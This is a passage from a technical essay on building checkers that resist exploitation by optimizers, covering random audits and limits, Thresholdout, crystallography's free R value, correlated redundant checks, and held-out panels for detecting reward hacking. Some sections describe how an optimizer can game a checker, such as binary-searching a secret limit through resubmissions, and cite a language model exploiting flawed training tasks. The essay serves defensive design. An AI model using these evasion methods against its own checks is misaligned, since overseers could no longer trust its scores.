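Choosing laws at random makes sense only when testing all of them takes too long. Suppose a checker has 20 balances and time to test five. If it always tests the same five, an optimizer can violate the other 15 without being detected. If it draws five at random, a violation of one balance goes undetected 75% of the time, and a plan that violates four goes undetected 28% of the time. The draw needn't give every balance the same chance. In the refinery problem, the sulfur balance provided about nine tenths of the incentive,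 so a checker should test it every time.

A full audit might rerun a plan with tighter convergence and a better property model. Suppose the engineer audits 5% of accepted plans at random, and the audit never misses an exploit. An optimizer that gains $1,000 a day from each undetected exploit is deterred only if the penalty for a detected one exceeds $19,000 a day, the point at which the expected loss (0.05 × $19,000) equals the expected gain (0.95 × $1,000). Losing one plan out of a thousand is rarely that large a penalty. The engineer could increase it by discarding the whole run whenever an audit finds an exploit, but sound plans would be lost too.

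Random audits are better for estimating how common exploits are. If 60 random audits find none, the engineer can be 95% confident that exploits make up less than about 5% of accepted plans. Auditing only the highest-scoring plans wouldn't support that estimate. But the plant will use only the winning plan, so that plan always needs an audit.

### Random limits

Suppose the checker draws a new limit for each proposal, uniformly between 0 and 2ε. The average limit is ε, the same as the fixed tolerance. A positive residual r passes with probability 1 − r/2ε and earns λr if it does, where λ is the shadow price. The expected credit is

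λr(1 − r/2ε).

The expected credit is highest at r = ε, where its derivative, λ(1 − r/ε), is zero. A residual of that size passes half the time, so the expected credit is λε/2. In the plant that is $500 a day, compared with $1,000 under a fixed limit of 1 t/day.

The optimizer may also lose something real when the checker rejects a plan. Let m be the plan's real advantage over the next best option. Maximizing (m + λr)(1 − r/2ε) gives

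r = ε − m/2λ.

With a real advantage of $1,000 a day, the best residual falls to 0.5 t/day, and at $2,000 or more it is zero. The random limit therefore deters an optimizer least when the best designs are nearly tied, which is also when a tonne of nonexistent material is most likely to determine which design wins.

Randomizing the limit causes more false rejections. The random limit rejects a sound plan with probability |r|/2ε, where r is the plan's residual, and always rejects it if |r| exceeds 2ε. If sound residuals have a standard deviation of 0.5 t/day, the random limit rejects 20% of ordinary proposals, 15 percentage points more than the fixed limit. For unusual proposals, whose residuals have twice that standard deviation, it rejects 39%, which is 7 points more than the fixed limit.

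With 20 independent balances, drawing a separate limit for each would reject about 99% of ordinary sound proposals. Drawing one limit for all 20 rejects 54%, slightly fewer than the 61% under the fixed limit, because a loose limit then applies to every balance.

To keep the expected credit at or below λc, the checker must accept a residual r with probability no higher than c/r. The most lenient rule that does this accepts every residual up to c and larger ones with probability c/r, which makes it a better choice than a uniform draw. For c = 0.5 t/day, the checker can draw a number u between 0 and 1 and set the limit at 0.5/u t/day. The version in the table caps the limit at 2 t/day.

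| Limit | Best expected credit, one attempt | Ordinary sound proposals rejected | Unusual sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 t/day | $1,000 a day | 4.6% | 32% |
| Fixed at 0.5 t/day | $500 a day | 32% | 62% |
| Uniform between 0 and 2 t/day | $500 a day | 20% | 39% |
| 0.5/u, at most 2 t/day | $500 a day | 9% | 30% |

For a single balance and a single attempt, the last rule halves the credit available under the fixed limit of 1 t/day and rejects slightly fewer unusual designs. Any residual between 0.5 and 2 t/day has the same expected credit, but 0.5 is the largest that always passes. An optimizer that would lose a real advantage if its design were rejected therefore does best to keep the residual at 0.5 t/day.

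### When the optimizer can try again

These results change if the optimizer can resubmit a rejected plan at no cost and the checker draws a new limit each time. Under the uniform draw, a residual r passes at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (r/2ε)ⁿ. The expected credit is then highest at

r = 2ε(n + 1)^(−1/n).

| Attempts allowed | Best residual, t/day | Expected credit, $ a day |
|---|---|---|
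| 1 | 1.00 | 500 |
| 2 | 1.15 | 770 |
| 4 | 1.34 | 1,070 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 1,430 |
| 100 | 1.91 | 1,890 |

As the number of attempts grows, the residual approaches 2ε and the credit approaches 2λε, twice what a fixed limit at ε allows. The random limit is already worse than the fixed one at four attempts. An optimizer can gain slightly more by starting with a larger residual and lowering it after each rejection. The 0.5/u rule is already worse than the fixed limit at three attempts, because a residual of 2 t/day passes it a quarter of the time, which gives an expected credit of about $1,160 a day over the three attempts.

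If the checker instead draws one secret limit and keeps it for every version of a plan, each verdict narrows the range the limit could be in. An optimizer that tests the midpoint of that range each time can locate a limit between 0 and 2 t/day to within 0.002 t/day after ten verdicts. It can then use the whole tolerance, which averages 1 t/day over many draws, so the engineer gains nothing over publishing a limit of 1 t/day.

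A random limit therefore needs a cap on attempts, or a rule that withholds verdicts until the search ends. A cap is hard to enforce if the optimizer can make a trivial change to a rejected plan and submit it as a new one.

### Noise in strategic classification

Strategic classification studies how to make decisions about people who can alter what the decision-maker sees. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example with two groups of equal size, one qualified and one not. Acceptance is worth 1 to each person, and an unqualified person can imitate a qualified one at a cost of 0.5. If the rule accepts everyone who looks qualified, all the unqualified people imitate, so the decisions are right only half the time, and no other fixed rule does better.

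Suppose a random rule always accepts people who look qualified and accepts the others half the time. Imitation then raises the chance of acceptance by 0.5, which only matches its cost, so nobody has a reason to imitate. The rule is right about every qualified person and half the unqualified ones, so its accuracy is 75%.

More generally, Braverman and Garg measure a rule's efficiency as its accuracy minus the cost of manipulation to qualified people. They prove that a rule can reach the highest efficiency without anyone manipulating if no change raises the chance of acceptance by more than the change costs. The proof assumes that costs are never negative, that looking less qualified is free, and that a direct change costs no more than the same change in stages.

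In the theory, manipulation makes acceptance more likely, whereas in the plant a larger residual makes acceptance less likely but raises the score if the plan passes. Changing a figure in a table also takes an optimizer almost no effort, and if every change took none, the theory's condition would require the same chance of acceptance for everyone. The random limit deters the plant's optimizer through the risk of rejection rather than the effort of changing the figures.

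According to the theory, if a random rule is more accurate than every fixed rule, the decision-maker always has a reason to abandon it after people have responded. In the example, once nobody imitates, rejecting everyone who looks unqualified would be perfectly accurate. But if people expect that, they will imitate again. An engineer who sees the residuals shrink may likewise be tempted to return to a fixed limit, so the random rule works only if the engineer commits to it.

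Braverman and Garg suggest noisy information as an alternative. In their example, if unqualified people look qualified half the time by chance, a fixed rule that accepts everyone who looks qualified is also 75% accurate. Imitation again isn't worthwhile, and the decision-maker can't go back to a sharper rule because they don't have the more precise information it needs. A plant checker that estimates a quantity from a few random points has this kind of noise, but an engineer who already has an exact residual would have to discard information to add it.

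### Thresholdout

Secret sample points become less useful when they are reused, because an optimizer can learn from the check's results to satisfy the law at those points without satisfying it elsewhere. Statisticians face the same problem when they reuse a holdout set, the data they set aside to test a model.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst who overfit a holdout set by reusing it. She had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. She kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data.

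Their algorithm, Thresholdout, controls the analyst's access to the holdout set:

1. The analyst chooses a threshold, such as 0.04, and a budget. The algorithm adds random noise to the threshold.
2. The analyst submits a quantity that lies between 0 and 1 for each example, such as whether a classifier is right.
3. The algorithm averages the quantity over the training set and over the holdout set, and compares the difference with the noisy threshold, adding fresh noise for each comparison.
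4. If the difference is below the threshold, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst could already calculate that, so she learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the difference is above the threshold, the algorithm returns the holdout average with noise added, subtracts one from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
6. When the budget reaches zero, the algorithm stops answering.

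The noise ensures that no single holdout example has much effect on the answers, a property called differential privacy. The analyst therefore can't learn enough about individual examples to fit them. Dwork and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every answer is within a chosen error of the true average until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the budget grows more slowly than the square of that size.

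In the experiment with random labels, the accuracy Thresholdout reported was off by at most about 0.04. When 20 of the attributes carried information about the label, the analyst still found a good classifier.

For a physical checker, the training set would be sample points that the optimizer can see, and the holdout set would be secret ones. The quantity could be whether the design violates a law at a given point, so its average is the share of the design in violation. The proof's assumptions then translate as follows:

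- **Independent draws from one distribution.** This holds if the engineer draws the points independently and by the same rule.
- **A quantity between 0 and 1.** This holds for a share, but a temperature or a residual in tonnes would need rescaling.
- **No other access to the holdout set.** This fails if an AI agent can read the checker's files or measure its behaviour in some other way.

Even if all three hold, the guarantee is about an average, whereas a physical law has to hold everywhere. A violation confined to 0.01% of the design changes the average by only 0.0001, far below any practical threshold. The proof's formula also requires about 17 million secret points for 1,000 questions, a budget of 10, an error of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues say the proof's settings aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment worked with far fewer examples.

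The total mass balance has no sample because its residual is a single number. Only the noisy threshold applies to it, and an optimizer that can resubmit freely can still keep trying until a lucky draw of the noise lets it pass. Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version that responds only when the training average is too high, like a plant checker that limits only positive residuals.

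When a computer calculates the test, the engineer can draw new points for every proposal. A reusable holdout is more useful when test data are scarce, as with measurements from a pilot plant.

If the secret points must stay the same, the number of rejections matters more than the number of tests. Dwork and colleagues show this with a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no. Its guarantee comes from counting the possible sequences of answers. Suppose a checker reuses 300 secret points. A design that violates a law over 5% of its volume would pass by luck about once in 4.8 million draws. If an optimizer has received 999 verdicts with at most two rejections, there are about 500,000 possible sequences. The chance that its next design violates the law this badly and still passes is therefore at most

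500,000 / 4,800,000 ≈ 10%.

The bound is about 0.02% with at most one rejection but exceeds 100% with three, at which point it guarantees nothing. These are worst-case figures, but they are a reason to redraw the points after one or two rejections.

### The free R factor

Structural biologists have used a randomly held-out test for decades. In X-ray crystallography, they adjust a model of a molecule's atoms until it reproduces the measured intensities of diffracted X-rays, called reflections. The usual measure of misfit is the R value:

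R = Σ |F(observed) − k·F(calculated)| / Σ F(observed),

where each F is the amplitude of a reflection and k puts the two sets on the same scale. A lower R means a closer fit. But Kleywegt (2006), in *Model versus experimental data*, points out that adding parameters to the model can lower R almost arbitrarily.

Crystallographers once generally took an R value below 0.25 as a sign that a model was essentially correct. Researchers then built several models with deliberate errors in the path of the molecular chain and refined them to deceptively low R values. A low R value, like a small residual in a plan, was weaker evidence that the model was correct once someone had optimized the model to achieve it.

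In 1992 Brünger introduced the free R value, which applies the same formula only to reflections left out of the fitting. A model that has captured the real structure should predict these reflections too. According to Kleywegt, Brünger advised caution with any model whose free R is above 0.40. A large gap between the free and ordinary values suggests that the model was fitted to noise.

Random selection works only if the held-out data are independent of the rest. *Tools for macromolecular model building and refinement into electron cryo-microscopy reconstructions* puts the share of data usually held out in crystallography at 5–10%, but says an independent random selection isn't achievable in electron cryo-microscopy, because the data can be strongly correlated. One alternative is to leave out whole ranges of resolution. The sample points in a plant have a similar problem, since the temperature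 at one point is usually close to the temperature a centimetre away.

A small random set is also imprecise. *Validation of experimental charge-density refinement strategies* gives the standard deviation of the free R value as approximately

R_free / √(2n),

where n is the number of held-out reflections. With 1,000 reflections and a free R of 0.25, that is about 0.006, so one held-out set can't reliably separate models that differ by less. The paper recommends dividing the data into, for example, 20 sets and repeating the fit with each set held out in turn.

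Held-out data can also leak into the fit. *PDB_REDO*, which describes a procedure for improving structure models, treats a free R value as biased if it is lower than the ordinary R value, since a model shouldn't predict unseen data better than the data it was fitted to. The procedure also rejects held-out sets with fewer than 500 reflections. *Estimation of the quality of refined protein crystal structures* (2015) reports that researchers can manipulate both R values to make a model look better. IUCr's *Free R factor* describes a common practice of putting all the reflections back for the final rounds of fitting, which leaves no unused data to test the result.

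Some crystallographers think the test matters less than it once did. *Free kick instead of cross-validation in maximum-likelihood refinement of macromolecular crystal structures* argues that severe overfitting is no longer really possible, because modern programs keep bond lengths and angles close to known values. Plant designers could make a similar argument for simulators that enforce a balance exactly, but it would apply only to that balance.

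An engineer could create a "free residual" for a plant by hiding a few randomly chosen balances or sample points throughout a search and testing them only at the end. If the visible residuals are small and the hidden ones are large, the optimizer has probably fitted the visible checks rather than the physical law. The hidden tests must not influence any decision during the search, including an engineer's choice of which run to keep.

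### What randomness costs

A random check can give different verdicts on the same proposal, which makes faults in the checker harder to find. Recording the random seed, the number from which a program generates its draws, makes each verdict reproducible. The engineer can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the seed before any proposals arrive and disclose the seed afterwards, so that anyone can verify that the engineer didn't change the seed after seeing the proposals. But disclosure reveals the secret points and limits, so the next search needs a new seed.

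Random limits also make appeals harder to handle. Suppose two identical sound plans have residuals of +0.4 t/day, and the checker draws a limit of 0.3 for one and 1.2 for the other. The first plan is rejected, and its owner has a fair complaint. Braverman and Garg note that legal rules may require identical outcomes for identical applicants, which would prohibit a random rule. Granting a new draw on appeal lets the owner resubmit without penalty, which brings back the incentive to aim for a residual near 2ε. It is better to decide appeals with an exact recheck, which removes the disputed residual.

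Randomizing the checks does not help when a plan violates a law that none of them tests. In the isomer example, the plan with 100 t/day of product and no by-product has a residual of zero in every mass and element balance, so it passes any random selection of them at any limit above zero. A full audit can catch it only if the audit includes a test of what the reactor can make.

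## Redundant checks and what makes them independent

An engineer can run several checks in case one misses an exploit. Suppose the engineer runs three on every proposal. Each misses 10% of exploits and wrongly flags 5% of sound proposals, and their mistakes are independent, so an error by one check doesn't make an error by another more likely. The results depend on how many checks must flag a proposal before the engineer rejects it.

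| Rule | Exploits accepted | Sound proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One check on its own | 10% | 5% |
| Any one of three can reject | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree to reject | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to reject | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Under the second rule, an exploit passes only if all three checks miss it, which has probability 0.1³, or 0.001. A sound proposal has to satisfy all three, so it survives with probability 0.95³, or 0.857. Under the third rule, an exploit passes if at least two checks miss it, which has probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

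Rejecting a proposal when any one check objects, rather than requiring two objections, catches another 2.7% of exploits but loses another 13.5% of sound proposals. If one proposal in ten is an exploit, this is worthwhile only when a missed exploit costs at least 45 times as much as a false rejection. At the earlier costs, a false rejection wastes $20,000 and an exploit worth 1 t/day costs $30,000 over 30 days, so the engineer should require two objections. The isomer plan would cost about $894,000 over the same period, roughly the break-even point of $900,000.

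If an expert is available, it is better to send them the proposals that fail only one check. The expert would then see 13.5% of the sound proposals and 2.7% of the exploits. If the expert judges all of these correctly, the plant accepts 0.1% of exploits and rejects 0.7% of sound proposals.

### When the checks share a cause of error

Real checks often share a cause of error, such as the same faulty property data. Reliability engineers have a simple model for this. They assume that a share β of each check's misses comes from a common cause that defeats all the checks at once, and that the other misses are independent. If each check misses a fraction p of exploits, the probability that all three miss the same one is

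βp + (1 − βp)·p′³, with p′ = (p − βp)/(1 − βp).

Here p′ is the chance that a check misses an exploit that the common cause doesn't hide. The table uses p = 10%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Exploits accepted, any one can reject | Exploits accepted, two must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.8% |
| 10% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 2.1% | 3.9% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.8% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

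If a tenth of the misses have a common cause, the strictest rule accepts nearly 11 times as many exploits as it would if the checks missed independently. Adding more checks with the same weakness can't bring the share of exploits accepted below 1%.

The engineer can estimate the shared part by planting exploits and counting how many both checks miss. Suppose each check misses 20 out of 200 planted exploits. If the checks were independent, they would have about two misses in common. If they have 12 in common, the shared part is about 58% of each check's misses under the model. Like fuzzing, this method covers only the kinds of exploit that someone thought of.

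It takes far more data to show that independent checks are as good as the first table suggests. To be 95% confident that three checks jointly miss fewer than 0.1% of exploits, the engineer would need to test about 3,000 exploits without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability life-critical software needs.

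### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The best-known test of that assumption comes from software. In the 1980s, some engineers had several teams write the same program separately and compared the programs' outputs, expecting the teams to make different mistakes. Airbus controlled the A310's slats and flaps with two such programs, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by more than a set threshold.

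Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to each write a program from the same specification. The program reads simulated radar points, tests 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 programs first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million more tests and compared its 241 yes-or-no results on each test with those of a trusted reference program, counting any difference as a failure.

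The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests. If failures are independent and program i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of a joint failure on a given test is

1 − Π(1 − pᵢ) − Σᵢ pᵢ·Π(1 − pⱼ), with j ≠ i in the last product.

The Shape of Code's blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs failed independently, there would be about 127 joint failures in a million tests. The gap is much wider for larger groups, since the published failure rates imply that three or more programs should have failed together less than once in the million tests, but they did so 704 times. Eight programs failed together on two of the tests.

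About half of the 45 faults affected more than one program. Four programmers made the same mistake about a tolerance when they compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. Comparing cosines would work with exact numbers, but all the programmers had to use a supplied comparison function with limited precision. Near 0° and 180° a cosine hardly changes, so the function could treat the cosines of two different angles as equal. For example, the cosines of 0° and 0.1° differ by only 1.5 millionths.

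In another case, two programmers forgot one of the ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. One program failed 231 times as a result and the other 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Adding the first program as a check on the second would have caught none of those 37 failures.

Knight and Leveson were cautious in their conclusions. Their experiment used only one problem, the programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the programmers had little work experience. They concluded that assuming separate versions fail independently overstates their reliability, but they didn't claim that separate versions are useless. Some supporters of the method criticized the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson complained that critics had made inaccurate statements about it.

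*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) recently repeated the experiment with AI coding agents, which wrote 69 programs in three languages from the same specification. The 200 initial tests were passed by 48 programs. In a million further tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs came from different agents.

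Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle containing them. In another shared fault, some programs measured an angle from the other side, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but can change the answer when the comparison uses a relative tolerance.

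Voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues took a majority vote in every possible group of three programs, and the average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for the groups. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the single-program failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting did less to correct mistakes that programs shared, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

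### What a search does to the overlap

Unlike an optimizer, these experiments drew their test cases at random. Call the set of exploits that a check misses its *blind spot*. If one check is enough to reject an exploit, it passes only if it lies in the blind spots of all the checks. The size of that overlap matters when exploits are random, but against an optimizer the engineer needs to know whether the overlap, however small, contains an exploit that improves the optimizer's objective.

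If three independent checks each miss 10% of exploits, 0.1% of exploits will escape all three. A search that tried different exploits at random would have a 95% chance of finding one of these within about 3,000 attempts, and the circle-packing search by Wang and colleagues produced about 33,000 programs. Three weaker checks that each miss 30% of exploits would be safer if no exploit escaped all three, but an engineer who rated the checks one at a time would choose the first set.

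The search needs far fewer attempts if it learns which check rejected each one. It can look for a feature that gets past the first check, keep it, and move on to the second. With three checks that each have a miss rate of 10%, this takes about 30 attempts, ten per check, compared with an average of 1,000 when the search learns only whether a proposal passed all three. This assumes that getting past one check doesn't undo the success against another. Hiding the individual results from the optimizer therefore helps, though it also makes sound proposals harder to fix.

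Requiring two failed checks for rejection gives the optimizer more room than requiring one, because it only has to pass two of the three checks and can choose which two. For example, all three checks might test total mass, with tolerances of 0.5, 1 and 2 t/day. If one failed check is enough for rejection, the optimizer can use 0.5 t/day of imbalance. If rejection takes two failed checks, it can use 1 t/day, and if it takes three, 2 t/day. When all three tolerances are 1 t/day, the extra checks don't reduce the optimizer's gain of $1,000 a day under any of these rules.

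*No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour, draws the same distinction. A method that sorts a fixed collection of recordings needs good average accuracy, but one that supplies the reward for training must have no region that a search can exploit, because training drives the robot's behaviour toward any region where the score is wrong.

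### What two checks have in common

A second check is therefore best judged by what it shares with the first. The table lists five things the engineer can change, roughly in order of how much independence each adds.

| What differs between the checks | What the second check can catch | What both can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A slip in one program | A wrong method that both programmers chose |
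| The property data | A design that works only with one set of data | An error in measurements behind both sets |
| The governing equations | A law or approximation that fails in the first check | A stream missing from both descriptions |
| The system boundary | A mismatch between units or an unlisted stream | Wrong property data used at both boundaries |
| Simulation or measurement | Assumptions that all the simulations share | Conditions that the physical test never reached |

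The order isn't strict. A whole-plant balance, for example, has a different boundary from the unit balances but may use the same property data. The best choice also depends on the exploit. New code for the mass and element balances would not stop the isomer plan.

Changing the property data is often the easiest of these steps after new code. McGraw Hill's *Avoiding Pitfalls in Software Use*, from the same textbook chapter as the warning about small errors adding up across a refinery, recommends simulating a process with several thermodynamic property packages, which almost all simulators make easy. The packages are estimates, so it treats a simulation that works with only one as questionable. If the engineer has to change the design to make it work with several, the result should be more robust.

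The earlier model of random errors shows how much a second package can help. If 1,000 designs are equally good and each package's errors have a standard deviation of σ, the design that scores highest on one package has an expected error of 3.24σ in its favour. If the checker instead uses the less favourable of two packages' scores for each design, the winner's score is too high by about 2.0σ when the packages' errors are independent, and by about 2.5σ when their correlation is 0.5. The errors may well be correlated, since the developers may have fitted both packages to some of the same measurements.

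This rule also penalizes unusual designs, because packages are most likely to disagree about mixtures that few people have measured. BioSTEAM's simplest calculation for the nitrogen liquefier produced no liquid, so requiring all three of its calculations to agree would have rejected a working process. The packages should therefore be reasonable choices for the mixture, and when they disagree, it is better to review the design than to reject it automatically.

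Other assumptions stay the same whichever package the engineer chooses. McGraw Hill's example is the "logical operation", a simulator block that performs a step without describing the equipment. One block can split a liquid stream in a way that would take a series of real distillation and extraction columns, and some blocks perform separations that no equipment can. A plan that relies on such a block would pass with every package. A dynamic simulation, which follows the flows over time, is a better second check because it often fails to run with unrealistic settings.

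### A limit that ignores the design

A check is more independent if it doesn't follow the design's internal workings. Ding and Do (2026), in *NeutronGym*, describe a test environment in which language models design instruments that guide neutrons from a source to a sample. A simulator called McStas traces simulated neutrons through each design and reports the intensity, which is the number that reach a detector per second. For two of the six kinds of task, the score rises with intensity, so the environment also applies a conservation law:

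I ≤ Φ·A·Ω·Δλ.

Here I is the intensity and Φ is the brilliance of the source, the rate at which it emits neutrons per unit of area, solid angle and wavelength. A, Ω and Δλ are the area, the range of directions and the range of wavelengths that the detector accepts. Mirrors and guides can redirect or lose neutrons, but can't pack them more densely into that combined range. The limit therefore holds for any arrangement of passive parts, and checking against it doesn't require a good design for comparison. An intensity above 1.10 times the limit fails the check.

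The limit and the simulation have few errors in common. A fault that let neutrons pass through a mirror twice would inflate the simulated intensity but leave the limit unchanged. But both depend on the figure for the source's brilliance, so an error in that figure could affect them equally.

The limit is also a weak check on designs that fall well below it. If the best real design for a task reached 60% of the limit, an exploit could show 83% more intensity than that design and still pass. The energy limit for the solar structures had the same weakness. Ding and Do don't apply the limit to the other four kinds of task, where the model has to match the beam of a hidden design and gains nothing from extra intensity.

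More problems turned up in the tasks than in the physics. In one early task, training raised a model's success rate from 18.0% to 98.7%. But the prompt contained the two limits that determined the answer, and a simple rule that copied them succeeded 96.3% of the time. The screening test had tried only fixed answers, so it couldn't detect a rule that used information from the prompt.

Ding and Do added rules of that kind to the screen, and another flawed task still passed. No single answer solved more than 10.7% of its versions, well below the limit of 20%. But about a quarter of the versions accepted any design that let enough neutrons through. Every success had passed its own test, so Ding and Do noticed the flaw only from the repetition among the successful designs. The 141 successes included only 42 different designs, compared with 225 among 230 in a sound task.

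### Proteins with no bad angles

Structural biologists have found a similar weakness in a test that examines one part of a model at a time. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and two angles describe how the chain twists at each one. Some pairs of angles are common in real proteins, while others would push atoms too close together. A Ramachandran plot shows every pair in a model, and software counts how many are favoured, allowed or outliers.

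Sobolev, Afonine and colleagues (2020) show in *A Global Ramachandran Score Identifies Protein Structures with Unlikely Stereochemistry* that a model can have no outliers and still have an improbable distribution of angles. The usual standard for a good model, that it has no unexplained outliers, can therefore be misleading. *Zero Ramachandran outliers does not guarantee a “good” model*, a conference abstract on the same work, adds that the distribution can be wrong even within the favoured region.

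To fix this, they revived the Ramachandran Z-score, a little-used measure more than two decades old. It assesses the whole distribution of angles, so moving each bad pair just inside an allowed region isn't enough to produce a good score.

A plant checker can apply the same idea to its residuals. Suppose a plan has 20 independent balances, each with a limit of two standard deviations, and every residual is 1.75 standard deviations from zero. The plan passes all 20 tests. But the squares of the residuals, measured in standard deviations, add up to about 61, compared with an expected total of 20. Only about one sound plan in 200,000 would have a total that high.

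This second test uses the same residuals as the first, so it can't detect an error that leaves them all at zero. It also becomes less useful once the optimizer accounts for it, because the optimizer could keep most of the residuals small and use the remaining allowance on the balance with the highest shadow price, which was sulfur in the refinery problem.

### A panel that the optimizer never sees

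To find out whether an optimizer has begun to exploit its checker, the engineer can keep some checks out of the search. Wan and colleagues propose a procedure for robots that also suits a plant:

1. Train or search with the ordinary checker.
2. At regular intervals, take the results that this checker accepts and submit them to a panel of checks that the optimizer has never seen.
3. Record the share that the panel rejects.
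4. Compare the improvement in score under the panel with the improvement under the ordinary checker.

The last step gives a ratio, Δ(panel)/Δ(ordinary). A ratio of one means the panel confirms the whole improvement, and zero means it confirms none of it. A negative ratio means the panel score fell while the ordinary score rose. Wan and colleagues recommend reporting both changes along with the ratio, because the ratio is unstable when the ordinary improvement is small.

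For example, suppose the best plan's listed sales rise from $68,000 to $71,200 a day during a search. The panel recalculates the first plan's sales as $67,800 and the last plan's as $70,040. Listed sales improve by $3,200 and the panel's figure improves by $2,240, so the ratio is 0.7. About $960 of the daily improvement appears only under the checker the optimizer was trying to satisfy.

The share of rejected plans is harder to interpret, because the panel also rejects some sound ones. The panel of three independent checks from the start of this section, any one of which can reject a plan, rejects 14.3% of sound plans. If it rejects 15% of accepted plans early in the search and 40% at the end, the share of exploits has apparently risen from about 1% to 30%. But the search may also have moved toward unusual designs, which have larger residuals. If that has raised the panel's false rejection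 rate to 35%, only about 8% of the final plans are exploits.

Wan and colleagues also suggest labelling samples from the beginning and end of training in the same way and comparing the checker's error rate on each, which can separate the two explanations. For a plant, the engineer could apply an exact recheck to 50 plans from each stage and work out why each rejected plan failed. Wan and colleagues recommend searching directly for results the checker wrongly accepts too, since an ordinary sample may contain none of the rare exploits that training would eventually find.

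According to the survey, nobody has yet measured a robot checker in this way. The evidence comes from language models. Work that Wan and colleagues cite found that training with a weak checker produced gains that an independent panel didn't confirm, and the gap between the two scores widened as training continued. Comparing the scores several times during training is therefore more useful than comparing them once at the end, because it could show when they began to diverge.

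Computing time limits how often the engineer can do this. If the panel needs two hours per plan, testing 50 plans at each of 20 stages takes 2,000 hours. Testing only the first and last stages takes 200. Wan and colleagues found the same problem throughout their survey, where high scores from methods that are quick and need little computing tend to be the least informative.

Like the free residual, the panel must not influence the search or the choice of which run to keep. Choosing a few of the checks at random for each search doesn't remove this requirement, because the results can still influence later searches.

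The panel's limits are hardest to detect when it has the same blind spot as the ordinary checker. If none of its checks tests what the reactor can make, the isomer plan earns its extra $29,800 a day under every check, and the ratio is exactly one. At least one check should therefore rely on measurement, such as a pilot reactor run that shows how much product the reaction gives. Few teams could afford a run for every stage of a search, so the engineer would probably reserve it for the plan they intend to build.
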